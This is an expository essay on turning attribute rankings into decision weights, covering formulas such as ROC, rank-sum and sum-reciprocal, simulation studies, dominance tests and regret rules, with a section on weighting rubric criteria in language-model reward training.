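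They illustrate this with eight cars whose scores on four attributes they drew at random. At first, every correlation between attributes was positive. After they removed the four dominated cars, the correlation between the second and third attributes fell from 0.06 to −0.89. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scores 78.7. Equal weights would lead the buyer to choose a car that scores 65.1 under the true weights, 17 per cent less. Yet across the four remaining cars, the totals under the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.90. A high correlation between totals is therefore weak evidence that two sets of weights lead to the same choice.

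Rank-reciprocal weights, also from Stillwell, Seaver and Edwards, are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the second attribute gets half the weight of the first however many attributes there are. Compared with ROC, they give the top attribute less weight when there are up to six attributes and more when there are seven or more. They also give more weight to the bottom of the list. The last of ten attributes gets 3.4 per cent, against 1.0 per cent under ROC.

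The same researchers proposed rank-exponent weights, which raise the rank-sum points to a power p. A power of 0 gives equal weights, 1 gives rank-sum weights, and higher powers make the weights steeper. The analyst sets p by asking the person for the top attribute's weight. If the operator says that clearance carries half the weight, p is about 1.73 and the weights are roughly (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). The ranking alone left the choice between A and B open, but the operator's answer settles it without the formula. Once w₁ is 0.5, A's lead over B is 0.2w₄ however the other half is divided, so A scores at least as high as B.

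Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, observe that nobody knows whether a given person thinks in terms of a fixed budget of points or free ratings. ROC suits the first and rank-sum the second, and a person might be anywhere in between. Danielson and Ekenberg therefore propose sum-reciprocal weights, which add the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal patterns after scaling both so that the top attribute gets 1. They acknowledge that other mixtures are possible but see no sensible way to tune the proportions to an individual.

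With geometric, or equal-ratio, weights, each weight is a fixed fraction s of the one before. Roszkowska traces them to Lootsma in the 1990s, and *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) compares different values of s by simulation. Geometric weights suit someone who thinks in ratios, but the ranking contains no information about s. For the robot, A wins if s is below about 0.575 and B wins if it is above.

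| Formula | Weight of attribute i before rescaling | Weights for four attributes | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| Geometric, s = 0.7 | sⁱ⁻¹ | 0.395, 0.276, 0.193, 0.135 | 0.557 | 0.614 |
| Rank-sum | n + 1 − i | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.560 | 0.620 |
| Sum-reciprocal | 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n | 0.436, 0.273, 0.182, 0.109 | 0.587 | 0.616 |
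| Rank-reciprocal | 1/i | 0.480, 0.240, 0.160, 0.120 | 0.620 | 0.612 |
| ROC | 1/i + … + 1/n | 0.521, 0.271, 0.146, 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.621 |
| Geometric, s = 0.5 | sⁱ⁻¹ | 0.533, 0.267, 0.133, 0.067 | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| Rank-exponent, p = 2 | (n + 1 − i)ᵖ | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.660 | 0.627 |

B's total hardly changes from one formula to the next because its scores are similar on every attribute, while A's total ranges from 0.45 to 0.66. An analyst who sees a pattern like this should attribute A's win under ROC to the formula, not to anything the operator said.

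Even with graded answers, the choice of formula can change which option wins. The operator's earlier grades of "much", "slightly" and "clearly" more important placed the attributes at positions 1, 4, 5 and 7 on a seven-step scale. Danielson and Ekenberg adapt each formula by replacing ranks with these positions. Rank-sum then gives the attributes 7, 4, 3 and 1 points, or weights of (0.467, 0.267, 0.200, 0.067), and B wins by 0.620 to 0.607. Sum-reciprocal gives weights of (0.535, 0.220, 0.168, 0.076), and A wins by 0.658 to 0.614. Without the grades, B wins under both formulas.

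### Lower bounds and minimum gaps

One advantage of the centroid over the other formulas is that an analyst can recompute it when the operator gives more information. Llamazares derives closed formulas for many cases, using earlier results by Carrizosa, Mármol and others. The formulas apply when n constraints, together with the requirement that the weights sum to one, leave a set with n corners. Each corner is the point where all but one of the n constraints hold with equality, and the centroid is again the average of the corners.

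Suppose the operator adds that no attribute counts for less than a share ε of the total. The analyst gives every attribute ε and divides what remains in ROC proportions:

wᵢ = ε + (1 − nε) × ROCᵢ.

With a floor of 5 per cent, the weights are (0.467, 0.267, 0.167, 0.100), and B leads by 0.617 to 0.610. A floor of just over 4 per cent changes the choice from A to B. The largest possible floor is 1/n, which allows only equal weights.

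A minimum gap works in a similar way. If every weight must exceed the next by at least ε, and the last must be at least ε, the analyst first hands out ε to the last attribute, 2ε to the one above it, and so on up the ranking. ROC again divides the remainder:

wᵢ = (n + 1 − i)ε + (1 − εn(n + 1)/2) × ROCᵢ.

For the robot, A leads B by 0.632 to 0.621 at a gap of 0.02, and B overtakes A at a gap of about 0.033. At the largest possible gap, 0.1, the set again shrinks to a single point, the rank-sum vector. Rank-sum is thus the ranked weight vector that makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

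For people who want distinct weights but have no particular ε in mind, Llamazares proposes averaging an option's score over every possible ε, which is the same as using the midpoint of the range. For minimum gaps, the result is the average of ROC and rank-sum. A then scores 0.605 and B 0.620. Averaging removes the need to choose ε, but it assumes that all possible values deserve equal consideration.

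The operator might instead say that the gaps never grow going down the list: w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₂ − w₃ ≥ w₃ − w₄ ≥ w₄. The corners are now (1, 0, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and their average, the centroid, is (0.642, 0.242, 0.092, 0.025). Although the operator's statement contains no numbers, it raises A's lead over B at the centroid from 0.03 to 0.12. It doesn't rule B out, because B still wins at the last corner, which is the rank-sum vector.

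### Ties and partial rankings

The centroid also extends to partial rankings, as Barron and Barrett noted in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), but averaging the corners can then give the wrong answer. For the operator who puts clearance first and smoothness last and can't say whether speed or energy matters more, the weight set has five corners, because both (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) are allowed. Their average is (0.517, 0.217, 0.217, 0.050). This differs from the average of the whole set, so it doesn't maximise expected value when all allowed weights are equally likely.

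To find the correct average, the analyst splits the weight set into two parts, one with speed ahead of energy and one with energy ahead of speed. The parts are mirror images and therefore equally large, so the analyst computes ROC weights for each ordering and averages them, which gives (0.521, 0.208, 0.208, 0.063). The same method works for any partial ranking. If the operator says only that clearance matters most, the other three attributes can be ordered in six ways. Clearance keeps 0.521, and the others get 0.160 each. With many attributes there may be too many orderings to list, and the analyst can average a random sample instead.

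A tie between speed and energy leaves only the corners (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which average to (0.528, 0.194, 0.194, 0.083). Smoothness gets a third more weight than it does when the operator can't rank speed and energy.

Stillwell and Edwards give tied attributes the average of their ranks in formulas based on rank numbers. Speed and energy would both have rank 2.5, and rank-sum would give weights of (0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10). The method is quick, but it gives a tie and a "don't know" the same weights unless the analyst handles them separately.

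### The ordinal priority approach

So far the analyst has had numerical scores for the routes and needed only the weights. In the ordinal priority approach, which Ataei and colleagues introduced in 2020, people also rank the options on each attribute, and a linear program computes the weights and the scores together. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (Wang, 2024) shows that the program's solution combines two of the formulas above.

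With one person and K options, let wⱼᵣ be the weight of the option ranked r-th on the attribute ranked j-th. All these weights sum to one, and the program makes z as large as possible subject to

j × r × (wⱼᵣ − wⱼ,ᵣ₊₁) ≥ z for every r below K, and j × K × wⱼₖ ≥ z for the last option, where r = K.

At the solution every constraint holds with equality. Adding up the gaps from the last option to the r-th gives

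wⱼᵣ = (z/j)(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/K).

The sum in brackets is the ROC pattern applied to the options, and 1/j is the rank-reciprocal pattern applied to the attributes. An analyst can therefore skip the optimisation, multiply the two sets of weights and add up the products for each option. If several experts take part and are also ranked, their weights also follow the rank-reciprocal pattern.

The linear program's result depends on the multipliers j and r, which the method's designers chose, so it is not necessarily more objective than a formula. Without r in the constraints, neighbouring options would be equally spaced on any one attribute, and the options would get rank-sum weights instead of ROC weights.

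The approach also discards the distances between options. B beats route D on everything, so D can be left out. Among the other three, A ranks first on clearance and last on the other attributes, while B ranks first on speed and smoothness and second on the rest. The method gives B 0.398, A 0.351 and C 0.251. With the actual scores and the same rank-reciprocal weights, A beats B by 0.620 to 0.612. The order reverses because the method treats A's large lead on clearance, 1.0 against 0.6, as a difference of one rank. This may be an acceptable loss where people can't score the options. The robot can measure clearance in metres, so the analyst should keep the scores and convert only the ranking of the attributes into weights.

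## Which formula picks the right option

The robot takes route A under ROC weights and route B under rank-sum weights. Since the operator's true weights are unknown, researchers test the formulas on simulated decision makers whose true weights they have drawn themselves.

### The standard simulation

Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, describe the usual procedure.

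1. Draw the true weights by cutting the line from 0 to 1 at n − 1 random points, which makes every weight vector equally likely.
2. Draw a random score for each option on each attribute, then stretch each attribute's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1.
3. Find the option with the highest total value under the true weights.
4. Keep only the order of the weights, compute surrogate weights from it, and find the option that these favour.
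5. Record whether the two options are the same, and repeat a few thousand times.

A formula's hit rate is the share of cases in which it picks the best option. For ROC, Sarabando and Dias report a hit rate of 85 per cent with five attributes and five options, compared with 20 per cent for picking at random. With fifteen options the rate falls to 80 per cent, because more options are then nearly as good as the best one.

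ROC's mistakes tend to be small. It ranked the best option first or second in 97 per cent of the problems with five options and 94 per cent of those with fifteen. With five options, the average loss was 0.059 on the 0-to-1 value scale and the largest was 0.42. The average seems to cover only the wrong choices, because if it covered all decisions, another rule in the same table would have an average loss per mistake greater than the largest loss recorded.

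Sarabando and Dias also replaced the options' scores with equally spaced numbers based on their ranks, much as the ordinal priority approach discards the distances between options. With five attributes and five options, the hit rate was 79 per cent when only the scores came from ranks, 85 per cent when only the weights did, and 75 per cent when both did. Replacing the scores thus lowered the hit rate more than replacing the weights, which is a further reason to keep the robot's measurements.

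Barron and Barrett compared three formulas in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. They found all three surprisingly good at identifying the best option, and ROC the most accurate. However, Step 1 of the simulation makes the same assumption under which ROC maximises expected value. The simulation can therefore show how large ROC's advantage is under that assumption, but not whether real people's weights would produce it.

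In *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998), Jia, Fischer and Dyer tested whether an analyst should settle for a ranking. They simulated people who judge the ratios between weights correctly on average but with random error. Weights from these ratios led to better choices than weights from rankings when the errors were small or moderate, and did equally well when the errors were large. Both were far better than equal weights, and ROC did better than rank-sum. They concluded that ratios are usually worth the extra effort. But their simulated people had no systematic bias, while real people neglect ranges, which harms ratios more often than rankings. The simulation therefore probably makes ratios look somewhat better than they are.

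### Changing how the true weights arise

The draw in step 1 corresponds to point allocation. Lakmayer and Danielson also tested the formulas on weights from free ratings and on mixtures of the two, varied in steps of 10 per cent. They ran ten batches of 100,000 decisions for each mixture. The table gives hit rates in per cent for decisions with as many options as attributes.

| Attributes | Formula | Points | Half and half | Ratings |
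|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ROC | 90.3 | 88.9 | 87.3 |
| 3 | Rank-sum | 88.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 3 | Sum-reciprocal | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 6 | ROC | 84.8 | 82.5 | 79.9 |
| 6 | Rank-sum | 79.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| 6 | Sum-reciprocal | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| 12 | ROC | 83.4 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| 12 | Rank-sum | 73.1 | 80.4 | 87.7 |
| 12 | Sum-reciprocal | 80.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 |

ROC picks the right option more often when people divide points among the attributes, and rank-sum does when they rate each attribute freely. The choice of formula hardly matters with three attributes, but with twelve, the wrong one lowers the hit rate by 10 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. These gaps are too large to be noise, since repeating a batch with new random numbers typically changed a hit rate by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

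The average true weights, which Lakmayer and Danielson computed from a million draws, show why. For six attributes, ordered from largest weight to smallest, these averages compare with the formulas' weights as follows.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true weights, points | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ROC | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
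| Average true weights, ratings | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Rank-sum | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum-reciprocal | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Each winning formula reproduces the average of the weights that the simulation drew, so a result showing that one formula is best mostly restates the study's assumption about what weights people hold.

Sum-reciprocal weights lie between ROC and rank-sum weights at the top of the list, and their hit rate varies by only about two points across mixtures. But with six or twelve attributes, sum-reciprocal has the highest hit rate of the three only when ratings make up 30 to 50 per cent of the mixture. Outside that range, ROC or rank-sum beats it, by as much as 6 points with twelve attributes. Lakmayer and Danielson still prefer sum-reciprocal because an analyst can't know which process a person's weights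 resemble, and its worst result is much better than the worst result of either ROC or rank-sum.

### What the ranking itself is worth

The same study provides a baseline for judging all these differences by varying the fraction s in the geometric weights. The weights are equal when s is 1, and the top attribute gets all the weight when s is 0. When s is above 1, lower-ranked attributes get more weight, as if someone had entered the ranking backwards. Lakmayer and Danielson ran these cases with a different generator, which drew weights for a longer scale of positions and kept only some of them. The figures below, for six attributes and six options, are therefore comparable with each other but not with the earlier table.

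| Weights | Points | Half and half | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards, s = 1.25 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Equal | 53.9 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Top attribute only | 59.2 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Sum-reciprocal | 78.9 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Sum-reciprocal with grades | 88.4 | 86.2 | 84.7 |

Using the ranking raises the hit rate 22 to 25 points above that of equal weights. In the earlier table, the three formulas differed by at most about 7 points for a problem of this size. Knowing the order therefore improves the hit rate several times as much as choosing the right formula does, but a reversed order gives a lower hit rate than equal weights.

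With only three attributes, choosing by the top-ranked attribute alone picks the right option 78 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 72 per cent for equal weights and 84 to 87 per cent for sum-reciprocal weights.

These gains depend on the simulation drawing each attribute's scores independently. Equal weights would lose less if options that scored well on one attribute tended to score well on the others, and perhaps more if the analyst first removed the dominated options, as with Stillwell and Edwards's cars.

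The last row of the table adds grades such as "slightly" and "much" more important. These grades help a great deal when people divide points but not at all when they rate freely. In a companion comparison of more formulas, also with six attributes and free ratings, grades raised rank-sum from 86.0 to 92.6 per cent but lowered rank-reciprocal from 78.9 to 65.4. The simulated people always stated the correct number of steps, which real people won't always do, so even the improvements are probably overstated.

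### A result that points to a faulty test

Lakmayer and Danielson also report that their linear programming rule, LP, performs far worse than any formula. LP finds the highest total that each option could reach under any weights in the ranked weight set, then picks the option with the largest such total. Averaged over all mixtures, it picks the right option 33.9 per cent of the time with three options, 15.7 with six, 11.4 with nine and 8.4 with twelve. Random picking would be right about as often, at 33.3, 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 per cent.

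They explain this by a mismatch between what the program maximises and what the person wants. The rule is certainly too optimistic, but that can't make it as bad as random picking. Suppose the scores on each attribute run from 0 to 1, as in the standard simulation. The option that is best on the top attribute then totals 1 when that attribute has all the weight, and no other option can exceed that. Apart from ties, the LP rule would always choose the same option as someone who looks only at the top attribute, and that person was right 47 to 59 per cent of the time with six options. Without this scaling the two rules would sometimes differ, but the LP rule should still beat random picking because it takes the scores into account.

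A second run makes it even more likely that the test is faulty. Lakmayer and Danielson narrowed the weight set by requiring each gap between weights to be at least its average size. With three attributes and weights generated by dividing points among them, every remaining weight vector gives the top attribute at least 61 per cent of the weight, yet the hit rate stayed at about a third.

The result is therefore not evidence against dominance or regret, which also use linear programming but solve different problems with it. Sarabando and Dias cite simulations in which rules based on an option's worst total, or on its maximum regret, generally chose one of the best options, though ROC had a higher hit rate.

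### Weights that people actually gave

The formula that wins a simulation depends on the assumed distribution of weights, so the useful evidence comes from real weights. In *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, Burk and Nehring (2023) collected a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in practice, reduced each set to a ranking, and measured how close eight formulas came to the original weights. Their main measure was the straight-line distance between the original weight vector and the formula's, and they also used three others.

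Sum-reciprocal weights came closest on average on all four measures. Geometric weights with a ratio of 0.716 did as well on three of them, rank-sum was generally next, and ROC did relatively poorly. The sum-reciprocal and geometric weights are almost the same. For six attributes, the geometric weights are (0.33, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12, 0.09, 0.06), which differ from the sum-reciprocal weights by about 0.01 at most. Burk and Nehring presumably chose that ratio to fit their data, whereas sum-reciprocal has no parameter to tune.

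This is consistent with the earlier simulations and suggests that real weights are, on average, flatter than dividing points among the attributes would make them, and somewhat steeper than rating each attribute independently would.

This evidence also has limits. A formula's weights can be close to a person's and still pick the wrong option when two options are nearly tied, and the distance between the weights doesn't measure how often that happens. Elicited weights may differ from true weights, so a formula that matches them will match some of the errors people make about ranges. I would still trust this evidence more than any simulation because it is the only comparison here that starts from what people said.

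### Labels turned into numbers in rubric rewards

Developers of language models now routinely turn coarse judgments of importance into weights. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, which is the additive value model with scores of 0 or 1. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each criterion, then chose the weights by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", which marks an error to avoid. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses only two levels and weights explicit requirements twice as much as general principles.

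When each option scores 0 or 1 on every criterion, small changes to the weights often don't affect which option wins. The first scheme gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so one essential criterion outweighs three optional ones (0.9) but not four (1.2). Any optional weight between 0.25 and 0.33 would give the same two results.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the labels by training a model with and without them and scoring it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 37.2 per cent with the full rubrics and 38.8 per cent without the labels, when minor criteria counted as much as major ones. With only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9 per cent. The test removed the labels entirely, so it doesn't show whether giving them different numbers would have worked better.

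Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, isolated the effect of the weights more cleanly by changing only the weights and keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. They used six benchmarks of response pairs, each labeled with the preferred response. Using importance levels in the style of Gunjal and colleagues identified the preferred response 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points more often than using equal weights. Asking a language model for numerical weights directly was less reliable, ranging from 0.9 points worse than equal weights to 0.8 points better.

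In their own method, Yang and colleagues ask only which of two criteria matters more. They ask each question in both orders, treat conflicting answers as a tie, and enter a fixed ratio α in a comparison matrix whenever one criterion wins. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, as in the analytic hierarchy process. This method scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than equal weights. They chose α separately for each benchmark, which gave the method some advantage, but accuracy was stable for all the values they tried from 2 upwards.

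If the comparisons form a complete ranking of n criteria, the method gives the familiar geometric weights. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the eigenvector equation shows that each weight is the same fraction, s = α^(−2/n), of the one above it. For the robot's four attributes, α = 2 gives s = 0.71 and route B, while α = 4 gives s = 0.5 and route A. The choice switches at an α of about 3. The value of α can therefore decide a close case like this one, even though it barely affects average accuracy on a benchmark.

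Yang and colleagues also found that their weights worked better than equal ones in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rates of three small models rose from 19.1 to 23.5 per cent, from 33.8 to 37.7 per cent and from 43.7 to 46.4 per cent.

Other results are less favourable. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a benchmark's official importance weights with equal weights in ten combinations of judge and scoring method. The official weights ranked a whole group of responses correctly more often in four combinations, less often in four and equally often in two. But the correct ranking was based on the number of criteria each response met, which made equal weights the true weights, so the test could hardly have favoured weighting by importance.

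Fan and colleagues' more useful finding is that a label's number may not be the criterion's actual weight. When the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, the effective weight is the number multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet the criterion and those that don't. This is the same problem as with attribute ranges. For one judge, the gap averaged 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. An "important" criterion with a gap of 31 would count as much as an "essential" one with a gap of 22. Dividing by the gap removes this imbalance, but in their tests with this judge's raw scores it made the rankings worse, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps.

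*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared weights that a judge wrote for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and the two were within a point of each other on usefulness. In contrast, *MetaRubric* (2026) found a benefit from revising both the wording and the weights of criteria during training. When both were frozen, scores were 3.2 points lower on a hard version of HealthBench and 4.4 points lower on MMOral-OPG, a benchmark of dental X-rays, though part of that loss came from the frozen wording.

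These studies suggest that knowing which criteria matter more usually adds a few points, and that knowing the exact weights matters less. The gain is much smaller than the 22 to 25 points in the choice simulations. One likely reason is that good responses tend to meet many criteria at once, which makes equal weights harder to beat than when scores are independent. The judge's errors also limit how well any set of weights can do.

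### Choosing a formula

Sum-reciprocal weights are the best choice when an analyst has only a ranking and does not know how the person would have arrived at numbers. They come closest to the weights people actually gave, and their hit rate drops least when the analyst guesses the distribution wrong. ROC is better if the person would naturally divide a fixed budget, and rank-sum is better if they would rate each attribute separately. The choice of formula rarely matters with three attributes but can matter a good deal with twelve.

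It takes little effort to run all three formulas and see whether they agree. For the robot, sum-reciprocal and rank-sum choose B, and ROC chooses A. The default is therefore B, but the disagreement is a reason to ask the operator one more question before relying on any formula. Given the ranking, A is at least as good whenever clearance carries half of the weight or more, and B is better whenever clearance carries less than about 45 per cent. The operator may well be able to say whether the weight on clearance is above or below that narrow range.

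## Deciding without fixing the weights: dominance, regret and shares of the weight set

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a formula can keep the whole weight set instead. For the four delivery routes, this rules out C and D. Choosing between A and B then requires either a rule for deciding under uncertainty or another question to the operator.

### Testing for dominance

To test whether option a dominates option b, the analyst looks for the weight vector that is least favourable to a:

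minimise w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ over the weight set, where dᵢ = vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b).

If the minimum is zero or more, a is never worse than b, and it dominates b unless the two always tie. Finding the minimum is a linear program because the scores are known and only the weights vary. Each ordered pair of options needs its own small program, so the four routes need 12 and fifty options would need 2,450.

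Suppose first that the analyst knows only the signs, so the weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to one. The least favourable weights then put all the weight on the attribute where a does worst against b, and the minimum is the smallest of the differences dᵢ. Route D drops out because B beats it on every attribute. B also leads C by 0.1 on clearance, speed and smoothness, but trails it by 0.1 on energy. C survives because someone who cared only about energy would choose it.

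The operator's ranking excludes such a person. Kirkwood and Sarin's *Ranking with Partial Information* (1985), which compares materials for containing nuclear waste, derives conditions for ranking a pair of options when the weights are only partly known. For a full ranking, the test needs nothing more than addition. Let Dₖ = d₁ + … + dₖ be the running total of the differences, taken in rank order. Then

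w·d = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Dₙ₋₁ + wₙDₙ.

The two sides are equal because d₁ appears in every running total, so its coefficients on the right add up to w₁. d₂ appears in all but the first, so its coefficients add up to w₂, and so on. In the ranked weight set none of the gaps is negative, so if no running total is negative, w·d can't be negative either. Conversely, if some Dₖ is negative, the ranking allows the first k attributes to share all the weight equally, and a's lead is then Dₖ/k, which is negative. So a dominates b exactly when every running total of a's scores is at least as large as b's and at least one is larger.

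| Route | Clearance | + speed | + energy | + smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

B is ahead of C in every column, so the ranking is enough to eliminate C. A is ahead of B in the first column but behind it in the last, so neither dominates the other. The running totals also give the smallest possible lead, which is the lowest value of Dₖ/k. For B over C, that is the lowest of 0.1, 0.2/2, 0.1/3 and 0.2/4, or about 0.033.

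The operator could eliminate C with a single answer, that clearance matters at least as much as energy, without ranking all four attributes. That answer limits energy to at most half the weight, and B is at least as good as C whenever this holds.

With other kinds of answer, such as bounds and ratios, the analyst can evaluate w·d at every corner of the weight set or solve the linear program. According to Punkka, early methods listed the corners, and linear programs became more common as computers got faster. Later answers can't overturn a finding of dominance, because they only shrink the weight set, and an option that is at least as good as another throughout the weight set is also at least as good throughout any part of it.

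### Options that nobody would rank first

An option can be undominated and still not be the best for any weights in the weight set. Hazen's *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) therefore treats dominance and potential optimality as separate questions. An option is potentially optimal if it is the best for at least one weight vector in the set.

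Suppose the robot's operator cares only about clearance and speed and has not ranked them. Route X scores (1, 0), route Y scores (0, 1) and route Z scores (0.4, 0.4). Z beats X if speed has all the weight and beats Y if clearance does, so neither X nor Y dominates Z. But one of the two attributes always has at least half the weight, so the better of X and Y always scores at least 0.5, while Z scores 0.4.

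To test option a for potential optimality, the analyst compares it with all its rivals at once:

maximise s, subject to w·(v(a) − v(b)) ≥ s for every other option b, with w in the weight set.

Option a is potentially optimal if the largest s is zero or more. For Z, the largest s is −0.1, which occurs at equal weights, so Z is not potentially optimal. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for testing dominance and potential optimality under any linear constraints on the weights.

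The analyst can drop Z if the operator will keep answering questions until the weights are clear, because Z will never have the highest total. If the decision has to be made now, Z is the cautious choice, because its total is certain to be 0.4, while X and Y could each score 0. For this reason, Salo and Hämäläinen criticize methods that recommend only potentially optimal options as rather optimistic.

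There is a good reply to them when the weight set is convex. The average of any probability distribution over the weights then lies inside the set. An option's expected value is its value at that average, and some other option is better than Z there. So nobody who maximises expected value would choose Z, whatever probabilities they assign. The case for Z has to rest on avoiding bad outcomes for their own sake.

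### When the scores are uncertain too

So far the scores have been exact. If the analyst knows only that B's clearance score is between 0.55 and 0.65, the total contains a product of two unknowns, the weight and the score, and the program is no longer linear.

The simplest remedy relies on the weights being non-negative. Whatever the weights are, a does worst against b when each of a's scores is at its lower bound and each of b's is at its upper bound, so the analyst can fix the scores there and solve the usual linear program. If the operator has instead ranked the options on an attribute, or ranked the differences between them, the analyst first finds the smallest possible vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) for each attribute separately and then optimises over the weights. This gives the exact answer as long as no constraint ties the scores on one attribute to those on another, or to the weights.

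A third approach replaces each product wᵢvᵢ(a) with a new variable xᵢ. The bounds on B's clearance become 0.55w₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.65w₁, which are linear again. It also allows statements about whole options, such as "I prefer B to A", because an option's total is the sum of its new variables.

Small errors in the scores can remove dominance. If every score of B and C could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the worst-case differences between B and C are 0.08, 0.08, −0.12 and 0.08. Their running totals are 0.08, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.12, so B still dominates C. With errors of 0.02, the third running total is −0.02, and B no longer dominates C. This calculation assumes that B's scores can be too high while C's are too low. A miscalibrated distance sensor that shifted both clearance scores by the same amount would leave their difference unchanged, and the analyst should then constrain the difference instead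 of the two scores.

### How many options are left

The standard complaint about dominance is that it seldom produces a decision. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) says that dominance is often hard to establish. Salo and Hämäläinen think a single winner is unlikely while the weight set is large, particularly when there are many options with correlated scores.

For a single pair of options, a ranking of the weights establishes dominance more often than this suggests. Suppose all the scores are independent random draws from the same range. If the analyst knows only the signs of the weights, the chance that one option dominates the other is 2/2ⁿ, or 12.5 per cent with four attributes and 0.2 per cent with ten. With a full ranking, a classical theorem on random walks gives the chance that a given option's running totals never fall behind the other's. Either option could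 be the dominant one, so the chance of dominance is twice that, or 55 per cent with four attributes and 35 per cent with ten.

A decision requires one option to beat all the others, and the strongest options tend to be good at different things. *Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* measured how many potentially optimal options remain after ranking the attribute weights, using 14.4 million random problems with 3 to 15 attributes and 5 to 70 options. Only 5 per cent of the problems had a single potentially optimal option left. The ranking reduced the list to five in 81 per cent of cases and to eight or fewer in 97 per cent.

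The complaint is therefore right about the final choice, but cutting fifty options to eight is still useful. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend using dominance as a screen when scoring the options takes a lot of work, so that the analyst can concentrate on the few that remain. Having eight options left may also be less of a problem than it seems, because they may differ so little in value that the choice between them hardly matters. To find out, the analyst has to measure how much value could be lost by choosing wrongly.

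### Maximin and minimax regret

Several rules choose between options like A and B without assigning probabilities to the weights. The maximin rule chooses the option whose lowest possible total is highest. On the ranked weight set, an option's lowest total is the smallest of its running averages, which are its running totals each divided by the number of attributes covered. For A, these averages are 1.0, 0.65, 0.5 and 0.45, so its lowest total is 0.45, which occurs when all four weights are equal. For B, they are 0.6, 0.65, 0.633 and 0.6, so its lowest total is 0.60 and maximin chooses B.

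An option's maximum regret is the most value it could lose against the best alternative, and minimax regret chooses the option for which this is smallest. A's lead over B is 0.4 if clearance has all the weight, 0 if clearance and speed share it equally, −0.133 if the first three attributes do, and −0.15 if all four do. A's maximum regret is therefore 0.15 and B's is 0.4. B always beats C, so C can't raise either figure, and minimax regret chooses A.

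The two cautious rules disagree because one guards against a low total and the other against a large regret. Someone who needs a guaranteed level of value would choose B, whose total is never below 0.60. Someone who expects to learn the operator's true priorities later, and to answer for any shortfall from the best option, would choose A. Salo and Hämäläinen point out that maximum regret can also show when to stop asking questions. It is an upper limit on how much value further questions could add, so an operator who would accept a loss of 0.15 can choose A and end the interview.

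Maximin penalises options that are strong on attributes the operator has said little about. The ranking sets the minimum weight of clearance at only a quarter, and A's worst case uses that minimum. If the operator gave a further answer that raised it, A's standing could improve even though the route itself had not changed. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore advise analysts to question people equally thoroughly about all the attributes before applying such rules.

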